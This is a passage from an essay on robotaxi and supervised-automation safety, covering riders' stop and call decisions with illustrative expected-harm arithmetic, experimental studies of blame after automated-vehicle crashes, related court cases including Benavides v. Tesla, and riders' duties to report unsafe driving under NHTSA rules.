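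The study suggests that a passenger can reasonably help a supervising driver by telling him to put his phone away, or at least to avoid demanding activities such as chess.

### Riders who are asleep

Some robotaxi riders fall asleep. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg report from July 2026, describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. He woke almost an hour after the trip ended, when firefighters opened the door.

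Emergency crews in Austin call these cases "sleepers" and had 99 in Waymo's first nine months there. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. Only about 3 percent of the calls in Austin end with a trip to the hospital, but if the assistant cannot tell whether the rider is breathing, dispatchers have to treat the call as a possible heart attack.

These numbers are tiny for a company that claims half a million rides a week. But they leave out anyone who slept through most of the ride and woke when the car stopped, so they don't measure how many riders are asleep at a given moment. Robotaxi companies do not publish figures on sleeping riders.

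Still, an operator that welcomes tired and drunk riders has to make its cars safe even when nobody inside is paying attention. A rider who happens to notice a danger is a useful extra safeguard, but the operator would be foolish to count on one. Kasendar said the response made him even more likely to use Waymo.

### Where a stop leaves the rider

Riders who are awake can ask the car to stop, but they don't choose where. In April 2025, Becky Levin Navarro and some friends took a Waymo to Deep Eddy Cabaret, a bar in Austin. By her account in the Star-Telegram's *Woman and friends trapped in driverless car, TikTok video shows. Waymo responds*, the car drove past the bar, headed the wrong way and then stopped under an expressway bridge. It was stuck there for about five minutes with the group trapped inside while other drivers honked. She said the doors unlocked only after she told customer support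 they were recording a video for TikTok.

Waymo replied that the riders had pressed "pull over" themselves and could have left at any time by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. It also said that support staff never unlocked the door remotely. IBTimes UK reported that the screen in Navarro's video displayed an instruction for the riders to exit.

Both accounts could be largely true. Somebody may have pressed the button hoping to get out at the bar, and the car may have taken a while to find a place that met its criteria. The doors may have been working all along without anyone in the car knowing how to open them. Car logs could show whether and when someone pressed the button, but not whether the spot was as bad as it felt. Riders who have never used the door handles or the stop button will be slower and more frightened when they need them, so even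 a good stop can turn out badly.

The group reached Waymo's support staff but got little help. According to Audacy's *Passengers get "held hostage" by self-driving car in Austin*, staff told them, "We don't have a way to just physically move the cars."

### When stopping is the wrong remedy

Koopman's *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), an excerpt from his book on automated vehicle safety, lists reasons why someone might urgently want to leave a moving vehicle. The cabin might be on fire, another passenger might be threatening, or the rider might have an attack of claustrophobia. Koopman thinks the vehicle should sometimes honour such a request, though it should probably stop before letting anyone out.

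But he also describes people who need the car to keep moving. Someone may be trying to break in at a traffic light, or the rider may suspect that the officer pulling the car over is an impostor. In a wildfire, a car might stop at heavy smoke when driving through it is the only way out of a burning town, and its occupant might prefer to take the risk. A human driver can make these decisions and accept responsibility for them, but a rider who can stop the car and cannot override a stop is unable to do so.

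Koopman doubts that any single rule about who may override the car will work. An eight-year-old should not be able to get out of a school vehicle in the middle of a highway because he doesn't want to go to school, but a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand an emergency stop if the car is driving into floodwater. Drunk adults are a harder case, because disabling the controls for them would protect other road users from their bad decisions but leave them helpless if the car malfunctioned. Letting nearly everyone ask the car to pull over seems safe enough, because the car still chooses where to stop. A stricter standard would be reasonable for forcing an immediate halt.

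A stop button could not have helped a rider in Phoenix on January 7, 2026, when a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks near a construction area with a train behind it. According to InsideEVs' *Phoenix Customer Gets In Waymo. Then It Stops On Tracks*, the video shows the rider getting out before the train arrives. The car then drives along the track with its emergency lights on, stops again and reverses toward a railcar. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* says the rider jumped out when the car began to move, which would have been riskier, but InsideEVs and NDTV's *Waymo Self-Driving Car With Passenger Inside Gets Stuck On Rail Track* both say the car had stopped.

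The rider was surely right to leave, since the car was standing still and a train was coming. But getting out protected only him, because an empty car on the tracks still endangers the people on a train. An employee of Valley Metro, which runs the trains, saw the car, and the control centre heard about it immediately. Northbound and southbound trains then exchanged passengers and turned back. NDTV reports that the tracks were clear by 9:15, about 15 minutes after the employee saw the car. Waymo did not explain what had gone wrong. The rider may not have known whom to call, but in a case like this a call to 911 could do far more good than any button in the car.

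### When the chance of danger justifies a stop

A rider who is deciding whether to stop has to compare the harm he might prevent with the harm he might cause. Let *p* be the probability that his alarm is right, *H* the harm to expect if a dangerous ride continues, *r* the share of that harm that stopping would avert, and *S* the harm that the stop itself risks. He should stop when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *S*,

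which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *S* / (*r* × *H*). Suppose *H* is 100, stopping averts half of the harm and the stop risks 1. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2 percent. These numbers and the ones below are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate for a real fleet.

A threshold of 2 percent may seem to tell riders to stop whenever they feel nervous. It doesn't, because danger is rare and most nervousness is a false alarm. Take a million rides, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous rides, and suppose riders notice 90 of them. If riders also feel vaguely uneasy on 1 percent of the 999,900 safe rides, there will be 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an uneasy rider is in real danger is

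*p* = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent.

This is below the threshold, so he should not stop the car just because he feels uneasy.

Now suppose he sees something that happens on only 1 safe ride in 100,000, such as the car driving through a line of cones, as Slade's did. Only about 10 safe rides in the million would include it, so *p* is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90 percent. He should certainly stop if he can without a much greater risk than usual. Cones may be involved in far fewer than 90 of the 100 dangerous rides, but even if this sign appeared on only 10 of them, *p* would be 10 / (10 + 10), or 50 percent.

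The same arithmetic supports the earlier point that a good average safety record does not rule out danger in a car that is visibly going wrong. Suppose the cars become ten times safer, so that 10 rides in the million are dangerous and riders notice 9 of them. The chance that an uneasy rider is right falls to about 0.09 percent, but the chance that the rider who sees the cones is right falls only to about 47 percent, which is still far above the threshold.

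The other quantities matter too. If the car is likely to halt in a live freeway lane, *S* might be 30, which raises the threshold to 60 percent. A sign with a *p* of 90 percent would still justify stopping there, but one with a *p* of 50 percent would not. In Phoenix, *r* was about zero for a stop request because the car was already standing in the worst possible place. *r* also shrinks with every second a supervising driver waits. In the Munich experiment, braking at the speed limit sign would have averted nearly all of the harm, while braking just before the barricade would have averted very little.

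Nobody can do this arithmetic while the car is speeding up, but a rider can decide in advance to ignore a strange route and to act if the car hits something, enters a closed lane or drives toward people.

### Calling remote support instead

Calling remote support is less risky than stopping, but it may be less effective. Suppose a call prevents only 20 percent of the harm, because staff may answer slowly or misunderstand, and carries a risk of 0.01, mostly from wasted staff time. The threshold for calling is then 0.01 / (0.2 × 100), or 0.05 percent. The table gives the expected benefit of each action minus its risk, *p* × *r* × *H* − *S*.

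| What the rider notices | *p* | Benefit of stopping | Benefit of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague unease | 0.9% | −0.55 | +0.17 |
| A rare sign, on 10 of the 100 dangerous rides | 50% | +24 | +10 |
| A rare sign, on 90 of the 100 dangerous rides | 90% | +44 | +18 |

An uneasy rider should call remote support but not stop the car. A rider who has seen the car plough through cones should press the stop button and then call. Calling is worthwhile for the uneasy rider even if it prevents just over 1 percent of the harm, so he doesn't need much confidence in remote support to justify it.

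An occupant who calls for help needs an answer from somebody who can act. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way. Some of the company's remote staff were 8,500 miles away in the Philippines. If a car is about to hit somebody in four seconds, a call to remote staff comes too late to prevent it.

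The small value of *S* also depends on few people calling. If every uneasy rider in a fleet with half a million rides a week called, the company would get about 5,000 calls a week on these figures, and only about 45 would concern a real danger. Koopman warns that remote operators are expensive and hard to scale up, and that waiting for them could make an urgent situation worse. He expects particular trouble on New Year's Eve, when many callers will be drunk, and in natural disasters, when many riders will need help at once. At such times, a needless call delays other callers as well as taking up a few minutes of a staff member's time. But the company can hire more people, and discouraging callers to save on staff would be a mistake.

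Reducing false alarms would also help. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that drivers switched the automation off less often when the car showed them what it had detected, and that they were no slower to take over when they had to. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on silent failures, cites evidence that drivers responded better to automation failures when the car's planned path was projected onto the windshield. Both results concern drivers, but the same information could help robotaxi riders. If it cut vague unease from 1 percent of safe rides to 0.1 percent, an uneasy rider would be right about 8 percent of the time, which is enough to justify stopping under the original 2 percent threshold. A rider who sees cones across the lane while the screen shows an empty road also has a much better reason to press the button than vague unease.

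## Whom people and courts hold responsible after a crash

An occupant who misjudges these odds may be blamed if the crash injures somebody, and so may one who never had a chance to act. Most of the evidence on blame comes from experiments in which volunteers read a short description of a crash and rate how responsible each party is. The volunteers tend to blame the people inside the car more than Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would, and they hold even riders partly responsible. Courts have dealt mainly with supervising drivers.

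### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018; final version 2020), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, wrote stories about cars that kill a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and step in after a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, for instance, the machine is the main driver and the human is the monitor. The main analyses in the three experiments used ratings from 786, 382 and 586 people.

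In some of the stories, the main driver was steering safely past the pedestrian until the monitor swerved into her. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. A mistake added 63 points out of 100 to a driver's rating in the first experiment and 56 in the second. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference.

In the other stories, both drivers failed: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing. Participants blamed humans more than machines in these stories. They gave a human in the main role about 17 points more blame than a machine in the same role in the first experiment, and about 13 points more in the second.

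The difference seems to arise because people blame the machine less when they can also blame a human. In the second experiment, a machine driving alone got an average of 76 points for hitting the pedestrian. It got 60 if a human had failed to correct it, and 49 if it was monitoring a human driver and failed to correct them. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the difference. But the effect disappeared in the third experiment, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it may not extend to every kind of crash.

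Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient toward makers of faulty systems and suggest that federal safety rules may work better than lawsuits. They cite the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. Neither the car nor its driver braked, but the press focused on a rumour, which turned out to be unsupported, that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film.

The result suggests that people may blame makers too little. A maker that tells drivers to supervise can fairly rely on them to some extent, but much less than if people were good at supervising. None of this shows that people blame supervising drivers too much, since a driver who agreed to watch the road and let his car hit someone does deserve blame.

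### Drivers who could hardly have reacted

A driver's chance of preventing the crash should matter a great deal under the control condition. To see whether it matters to the public, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people one of five versions of a story. In each version, a partially automated car drives well for a long time, meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. He fails, and it crashes. The versions differ in what he was doing just before:

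- paying full attention;
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds;
- thinking for a few seconds about what to have for dinner;
- reading the news on the car's screen for a few minutes;
- daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer on 100-point scales. On average, they rated the car about 65 points lower than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. These gaps did not depend significantly on how distracted the driver was, so participants held even a driver who had been watching the road most responsible.

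Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware of the situation than attentive ones, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to take control. But their ratings of that ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. They assigned distracted drivers about 10 points more responsibility than attentive ones, although the plausible range ran from almost nothing to over 20 points. Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly between drivers who had chosen the distraction and drivers whose minds had wandered.

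In *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, Young (2022) summarises participants' reasons. Many thought the driver should have expected the automation to fail at some point. Some said he had chosen this kind of car and then not supervised it as he was meant to.

Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed his ability to control the car at that moment, and call the excess a "culpability gap". This is too generous to the driver who was reading the news, because he made himself unable to respond, much like a driver who lets himself fall asleep. The argument is more convincing for the driver whose mind wandered, since nobody decides to daydream. It is most convincing for the driver who was paying attention and still could not react in time, because it is hard to say what he did wrong.

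The comparison between short and long distractions is less reliable. In the paper's scenario table, the "long" daydream also lasts only "a few seconds". If participants read that wording, it would help explain why the length of the distraction made little difference.

PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021) cites research in which drivers were likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer for a semi-automated car's crash, although other research on partial automation finds that people blame the driver most. People who imagine themselves driving might well blame the automation and its manufacturer.

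### When the machine has nobody to share the blame

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, which seems at first to contradict the earlier experiments. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, each participant read several stories in which a driver's mistake causes a crash. Some participants read only about human drivers, and the others read only about automated ones.

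Participants in both studies blamed the machine more than the human overall. Franklin and colleagues had expected people to excuse a machine in novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle, and to excuse a human in complex situations that called for a split-second decision. Participants did blame both kinds of driver less when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame for mistakes was about 73 points out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But participants blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations. The comparison for simple situations was inconclusive.

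The two sets of findings are compatible because the designs differ. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car and had both fail, whereas Franklin and colleagues compared a human driving alone with a machine driving alone. People may hold machines to a higher standard but still blame a machine less when a negligent human is beside it. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they found between machines and humans was small. Their participants also rated only the driver, so the study does not show how people would judge a passenger.

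Kneer and Christen asked about a second person, although their story concerns a military aircraft rather than a car. A general sends the aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot is human in one version and an AI system in the other. The 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) rated moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

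Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The German difference is very large for this kind of research. Participants still rated the AI pilot's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale overall, though almost no philosopher thinks that such a system can be morally responsible. They also held the general 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent an AI pilot instead of a human. The average of the pilot's and general's ratings did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions.

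This fits Danaher's prediction that people will look for somebody to blame even when a machine caused the harm. However, the general gave the order to attack and presumably knew how his side chose its targets. The closest equivalent for a driverless car is an owner who sends it on an errand. A robotaxi rider is much less like the general, since he chooses neither the car nor how it drives.

### Riders who had no controls

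The best evidence about riders comes from *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024), which reports seven experiments with 2,668 people in China and South Korea. The experiments compared an owner in his own driverless car, a rider in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants in the driverless conditions first read that the car has no steering wheel or pedals and that nobody inside can take over any part of the driving.

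In the owner's version of the basic story, the car hits and injures a pedestrian who suddenly crosses a city road. The owner is looking at his phone, and the automated system does not work properly. Participants usually divided ten points of responsibility between the occupant and another party: the manufacturer for the private car, the manufacturer and operator for the robotaxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. They ignored the pedestrian's share.

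The table's last column gives partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in people's answers is associated with the type of ride, after allowing for their age, sex and whether they had a driving licence. Zero means no association, and values above about 0.14 usually count as large.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of the type of ride |
|---|---|---|---|
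| 1a | 393, China | The basic story | 0.181 |
| 1b | 391, China | Separate ratings instead of ten points to divide | 0.244 |
| 1c | 389, China | Participants imagined being the occupant | 0.193 |
| 1d | 371, China | The occupant had called the car and was waiting for it | 0.022 |
| 2a | 395, China | Added questions about the occupant's control | 0.174 |
| 2b | 360, South Korea | The same questions in another country | 0.081 |
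| 3 | 369, China | Added questions about foreseeability | 0.158 |

In every experiment with the occupant on board, participants held both owners and robotaxi riders more responsible than taxi passengers. Zhai and colleagues pooled five of the experiments and estimated the difference at 1.07 standard deviations for owners and 0.67 for robotaxi riders. Each participant judged only one kind of ride, so these figures compare the average answers of separate groups. Participants still gave most of the responsibility to the companies.

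#### Control and foreseeability

The second pair of experiments counts against the explanation that people mistakenly think a robotaxi rider has some control over the car. Before reading about the crash, participants rated how much control the occupant had over the driving, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of ride in either country. Participants who saw more control did assign more responsibility, but this was true for taxi passengers too, so it does not explain the difference.

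Foreseeability is a better explanation. In the last experiment, participants agreed more strongly that owners and robotaxi riders should have expected such an accident and the possible consequences of their ride. In the statistical model, this belief accounts for about 40 percent of the owner's extra responsibility (0.81, with 1.22 unexplained) and 45 percent of the rider's (0.48, with 0.58 unexplained).

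Even that conclusion may be too strong, because participants answered the questions about foreseeability after they had assigned responsibility. Some may have decided that the rider was partly to blame and then looked for a reason. Zhai and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as a general distrust of driverless cars.

In the experiment where the occupant was still waiting for the car, participants still held the owner more responsible than the others, but they no longer distinguished significantly between someone waiting for a robotaxi and someone waiting for an ordinary taxi. The pattern therefore held for owners but not for robotaxi riders, although the abstract describes it as robust whether or not the occupant is present. Robotaxi riders apparently receive extra blame for being in the car, much as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone would predict.

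#### Ambulance crews

People may also hold an occupant responsible for the vehicle because of his job. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if an automated ambulance crashed. The staff were told to assume that the crew did not have to steer or use the pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 chose the crew, eight the system or its manufacturer and five the fire department. For emergency driving, the numbers were 19, nine and six.

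Eighteen people chose the crew both times and gave it, on average, about 85 percent of the responsibility. They were judging their own profession, so they were not blaming a stranger to protect themselves. One respondent, however, would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on.

The survey was small, and its questions left out how the crash happened and whether the crew could have prevented it. Respondents may have assumed that an ambulance crew would watch the road however capable the automation was. Only one respondent had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle.

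### What written scenarios leave out

These studies measure moral blame less directly than their titles suggest, because most of them combine different meanings of "responsible". Awad and colleagues merged ratings of blame and causation because participants answered both similarly. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense. Zhai and colleagues asked about causation, blame and legal responsibility separately, but averaged the answers because they were similar. A participant who gives a robotaxi rider two points out of ten might mean that the rider did something wrong, or only that the car would not have been there without the rider.

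None of the experiments tests how people judge a rider who notices the danger, has a stop button and doesn't press it. People would probably judge such a rider more harshly than the occupants in the study by Zhai and colleagues, and with better reason. Those occupants cannot intervene, and the story does not say that they saw the pedestrian.

Scenarios also give participants facts that lawyers would dispute at length. A participant reads that the system failed, whereas a jury may have to work out from data logs whether it was on. Jurors also hear from experts, see the injured people, receive instructions on the law and have to agree with one another. Franklin and colleagues expect news coverage and social pressure to magnify small differences between individuals, but a jury's discussions might correct some hasty judgments.

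Some evidence suggests that people react to written scenarios much as they do to real crashes. Zhai and some of the same colleagues had earlier analysed public judgments of the fatal Uber test crash in Arizona, then tested variations of it in a written experiment. In both studies, people held the test driver more responsible than Uber. Most people also learn about such crashes by reading a few paragraphs in the news, much as the volunteers did. Zhai and colleagues cite research in which judges, too, were harder on accidents caused by automated vehicles than on identical ones caused by people, so legal training may not remove this tendency.

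### Two criminal cases

Rafaela Vasquez was the test operator in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. A year later, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and Zhai and colleagues note that she was the only person to face criminal charges. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

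Federal crash investigators had reached a broader conclusion than the prosecutors. In 2019 they found that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash, but they also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Both findings can be right, since a company that pays people to watch a car that rarely makes mistakes should know that their attention will lapse. No one at Uber faced criminal charges for the company's failures.

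In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed both people in the Civic, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad, a private driver, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. This was widely reported as the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a common driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in June 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

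Because both cases ended in pleas, no jury decided how much the automation should excuse the person at the controls. The sentences were light for crimes involving deaths, perhaps because the judges saw the automation as a mitigating factor, but pleas and sentences depend on many other things. A jury might consider the question in the manslaughter case over the crash in Katy, Texas.

These prosecutions fit a longer pattern. Fortune (2020) reported that US regulators and safety investigators had repeatedly blamed inattentive drivers for fatal accidents in cars that needed supervision. This is expected when the law makes the driver responsible for watching the road. It is also easier to prove that a driver was looking at a phone than that a company's managers were criminally negligent.

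### Dividing the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case, a jury can divide fault between a driver and a carmaker. A federal jury in Miami did so in August 2025 over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was bending down to look for a phone he had dropped when his Tesla Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

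The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. McGee had already settled with the victims' side, so only Tesla was on trial. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the jury set compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

Tesla thinks it owes much less even if the verdict stands. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own share of $43 million, which would limit punitive damages to $129 million and reduce the total it owes to $172 million. The victims' side counts the full compensatory damages of $129 million, which would make the limit $387 million, well above the $200 million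 the jury awarded.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

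In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group, which supports Tesla, says the punitive award "has no legal basis" because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Morally, this argument is weak. Someone who is a third to blame for a death can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, and another person's recklessness does not make his own conduct any better. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages under Florida law is a separate question for the court.

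The appeal also depends on whether McGee's fault was separate from Tesla's. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side argues McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash. If they are right, Tesla helped cause the carelessness it blames. Tesla says McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed. On November 9, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company had again said, in its latest filing, that the driver's recklessness and not any defect caused the collision. The court had not ruled by then.

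The verdict partly supports the prediction by Awad and colleagues. The jurors gave the human most of the responsibility after both he and the car had failed. But they were not lenient with the maker, which they ordered to pay more than five times its share of the victims' losses. We can't predict from one verdict how other juries will behave, and jurors who want to punish a company can do so through damages without assigning it most of the fault.

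### Robotaxi riders in court

No court appears to have held a robotaxi rider liable for a crash that the car caused, but this is hard to confirm because many claims end in private settlements and small cases often go unreported. Lawyers who warn that riders could be held liable have good reason to cite any such case they know of, and Gazetteer SF's article on William Widen's warnings mentions none.

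We can't infer from the lack of cases what a court would decide. Fortune expected courts to work out liability for robotaxis by applying existing law to each incident, and quoted the law professor Bryant Walker Smith as saying "It depends". Since then, Texas has made the operator liable. According to Zhai and colleagues, the rules in Shenzhen, in southern China, require the owner or user to compensate the victim when a car with nobody in the driver's seat causes a crash. The owner or user can then claim the money back from the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective. This rule exposes private owners to claims, but it seems unlikely to affect robotaxi riders often, because a victim could claim from the company that owns the car.

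Even a small share of the fault could ruin a rider. In the last experiment by Zhai and colleagues, participants assigned robotaxi riders about one more point of responsibility out of ten than taxi passengers. If a jury assigned a rider 10 percent of the fault for a crash with the same losses as the one in Key Largo, in a state where each party pays only its own share, the rider would owe $12.9 million. The rider almost certainly couldn't pay, so the victims would go without that money. Leaving riders out when dividing fault therefore protects the injured as well as the riders.

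### Whether popular blame is evidence or bias

Some philosophers would take the experiments as evidence about what occupants owe. Participants assigned blame systematically, blaming whichever driver had made the mistake, assigning less blame when the situation was difficult, and assigning slightly more when a supervising driver was distracted. Their reasons also resemble those philosophers use. Saying that an owner should have foreseen the danger applies an ordinary condition of moral responsibility, and holding a general more responsible for sending an AI is close to Nyholm's view of supervisors.

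Shared expectations can also create duties. If nearly everyone expects a supervising driver to watch the road, and he knows this when he turns the system on, other road users can reasonably rely on him. The ambulance crews may have had a similar duty in mind. An employee who accepts a professional role can owe more than a passenger does, though what he owes still depends on what he can do.

Participants sometimes assigned blame in ways they would find hard to defend. Those in the study by Beckers and colleagues recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but ignored this when assigning responsibility. Kneer and Christen's participants blamed a machine, which cannot deserve blame. If people blame things that cannot deserve it, their blaming a rider is only weak evidence that the rider deserves it.

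The case that people are biased is even stronger when they judge robotaxi riders. Participants thought these riders, more than taxi passengers, should have foreseen an accident. For Waymo riders the opposite is probably true, since the insurers' research institute found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers. The participants' view was more reasonable for Tesla's early service in Austin, and for people in China and South Korea who had little experience of driverless cars. But a rider who looks up a good safety record before booking has less reason to expect a crash than someone who hails a taxi driven by a stranger.

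Participants blamed robotaxi and taxi passengers almost equally when the passengers were still waiting outside for the car. This is another reason to doubt that foreseeability explains the extra blame for robotaxi passengers, since someone who orders a robotaxi makes the same decision, and can expect the same risks, whether it hits a pedestrian on the way to him or after he gets in. The comparison comes from only one experiment and is between separate groups of people, but it suggests that participants were reacting partly to who was nearest to the crash.

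Zhai and colleagues think their participants' answers may reflect a social bias against people who use driverless cars rather than naivety, and they do not want lawmakers to write that bias into liability rules. They recommend public discussion and insurance to reduce the burden on users. Beckers and colleagues would tell the public more about how badly people supervise automation. This could help with drivers, but Beckers and colleagues' participants already knew that distraction makes it harder to take over, so information alone may not change much.

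A juror or newspaper reader could usefully ask what the occupant should have done differently. McGee should have left his phone on the floor until he had stopped, and Vasquez should have been watching the road. In the basic story by Zhai and colleagues, the rider was looking at his phone, but the car gave him no way to intervene. Apart from taking another taxi, it is hard to name anything he should have done differently.

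## Whether a rider should report unsafe driving, and what a report does

A rider who could do nothing during a dangerous ride can still report it afterwards. The danger may have passed too quickly for the rider to act, or stopping may have been riskier than carrying on, but neither is an excuse for not reporting it. Reporting takes no driving skill and doesn't leave anyone standing in traffic. It can also protect far more people than a stop request, because a fault in one robotaxi's software is probably present in every car that runs the same version.

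### The argument for a duty to report

The duty of easy rescue supports reporting as well as stopping, although the people a report protects are mostly strangers on later rides:

1. A person who can help prevent serious harm to others with very little sacrifice ought to do so.
2. A rider who has seen his car drive dangerously has evidence of a fault that other cars may share.
3. Reporting it takes minutes and risks almost nothing.
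4. A report has a real chance of getting the fault fixed sooner.
5. So the rider ought to report it.

The second step is easy to accept when seven Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes on the same day, but harder for a single strange turn. The third is safe enough to accept, because the car-shopping site Edmunds says people can file a complaint with NHTSA online "in just minutes." The fourth is the doubtful one, because the company may already know everything the rider could tell it.

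Even a small chance of speeding up a fix can make a report worth filing. Suppose a fault seriously injures someone every 100 days, and a report has a 1 percent chance of bringing the fix forward by ten days. On average, the report prevents 0.01 × 10/100 = 0.001 serious injuries. A 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a serious injury is worth ten minutes of the rider's time. If the report had only a 1-in-100,000 chance of speeding up the fix, the benefit would fall to one in a million, too little to make reporting a duty. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether a rider's account adds new information.

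### What a rider can add to the recordings

A robotaxi company can review its cars' recordings, which show speed and position much more accurately than a frightened passenger can remember them. After a serious crash, the company will usually know what happened before the rider reports it.

The company may not learn of a near miss unless a rider reports it. If the software failed to recognize a construction zone, it may also have failed to mark the drive as unusual. Staff can't watch every minute of half a million rides a week, but they can review the minutes a rider complains about.

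The rider also knows what happened inside the car. A phone log could show Slade's unanswered call, but not that he thought he was about to die. Most alarms are false, so fear is weak evidence that a car was in danger. But the company still has reason to want to know about the fear, because a terrified rider might grab the wheel or jump out.

Reports are more useful when the car is privately owned. In comments to NHTSA, the product-testing organization Consumer Reports (2026) described two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, from federal investigators a month later. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programs to transmit information about crashes. A supervising driver therefore shouldn't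 assume that the carmaker already knows about unsafe driving.

### What companies must report anyway

Federal rules already require companies to report many crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the companies it names must report a crash if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

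- **Five days after the company learns of it**, if somebody dies or goes to the hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For cars at Level 3 and above, this also applies when a vehicle needs towing.
- **The 15th of the following month**, for most other crashes at Level 3 and above that damage property. Companies can leave out a crash if the damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle ran into the automated one.

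A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A rider's message about a crash can start the company's five-day deadline for reporting it to NHTSA. NHTSA counts a company as having notice of a crash when the company receives information about it from any source, including customers and the media, even if the company has not checked whether the information is true.

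But the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts with another road user or with property. On a plain reading, a car that hits nothing has not crashed, even if it brakes so hard that its rider gets whiplash. Slade's ride may not have counted either. He said the car went through the cones, while Waymo wrote in its recall filing that its cars drove between them. The order did not require a report if the car touched nothing, but if it knocked over a cone and damaged it, Waymo had to include the ride in its monthly reports.

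In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to make companies report near misses because doing so would increase their burden. It says it also uses consumer complaints and media reports to decide what to investigate. This is the best reason for a rider to report a near miss to NHTSA, since the company might never have to.

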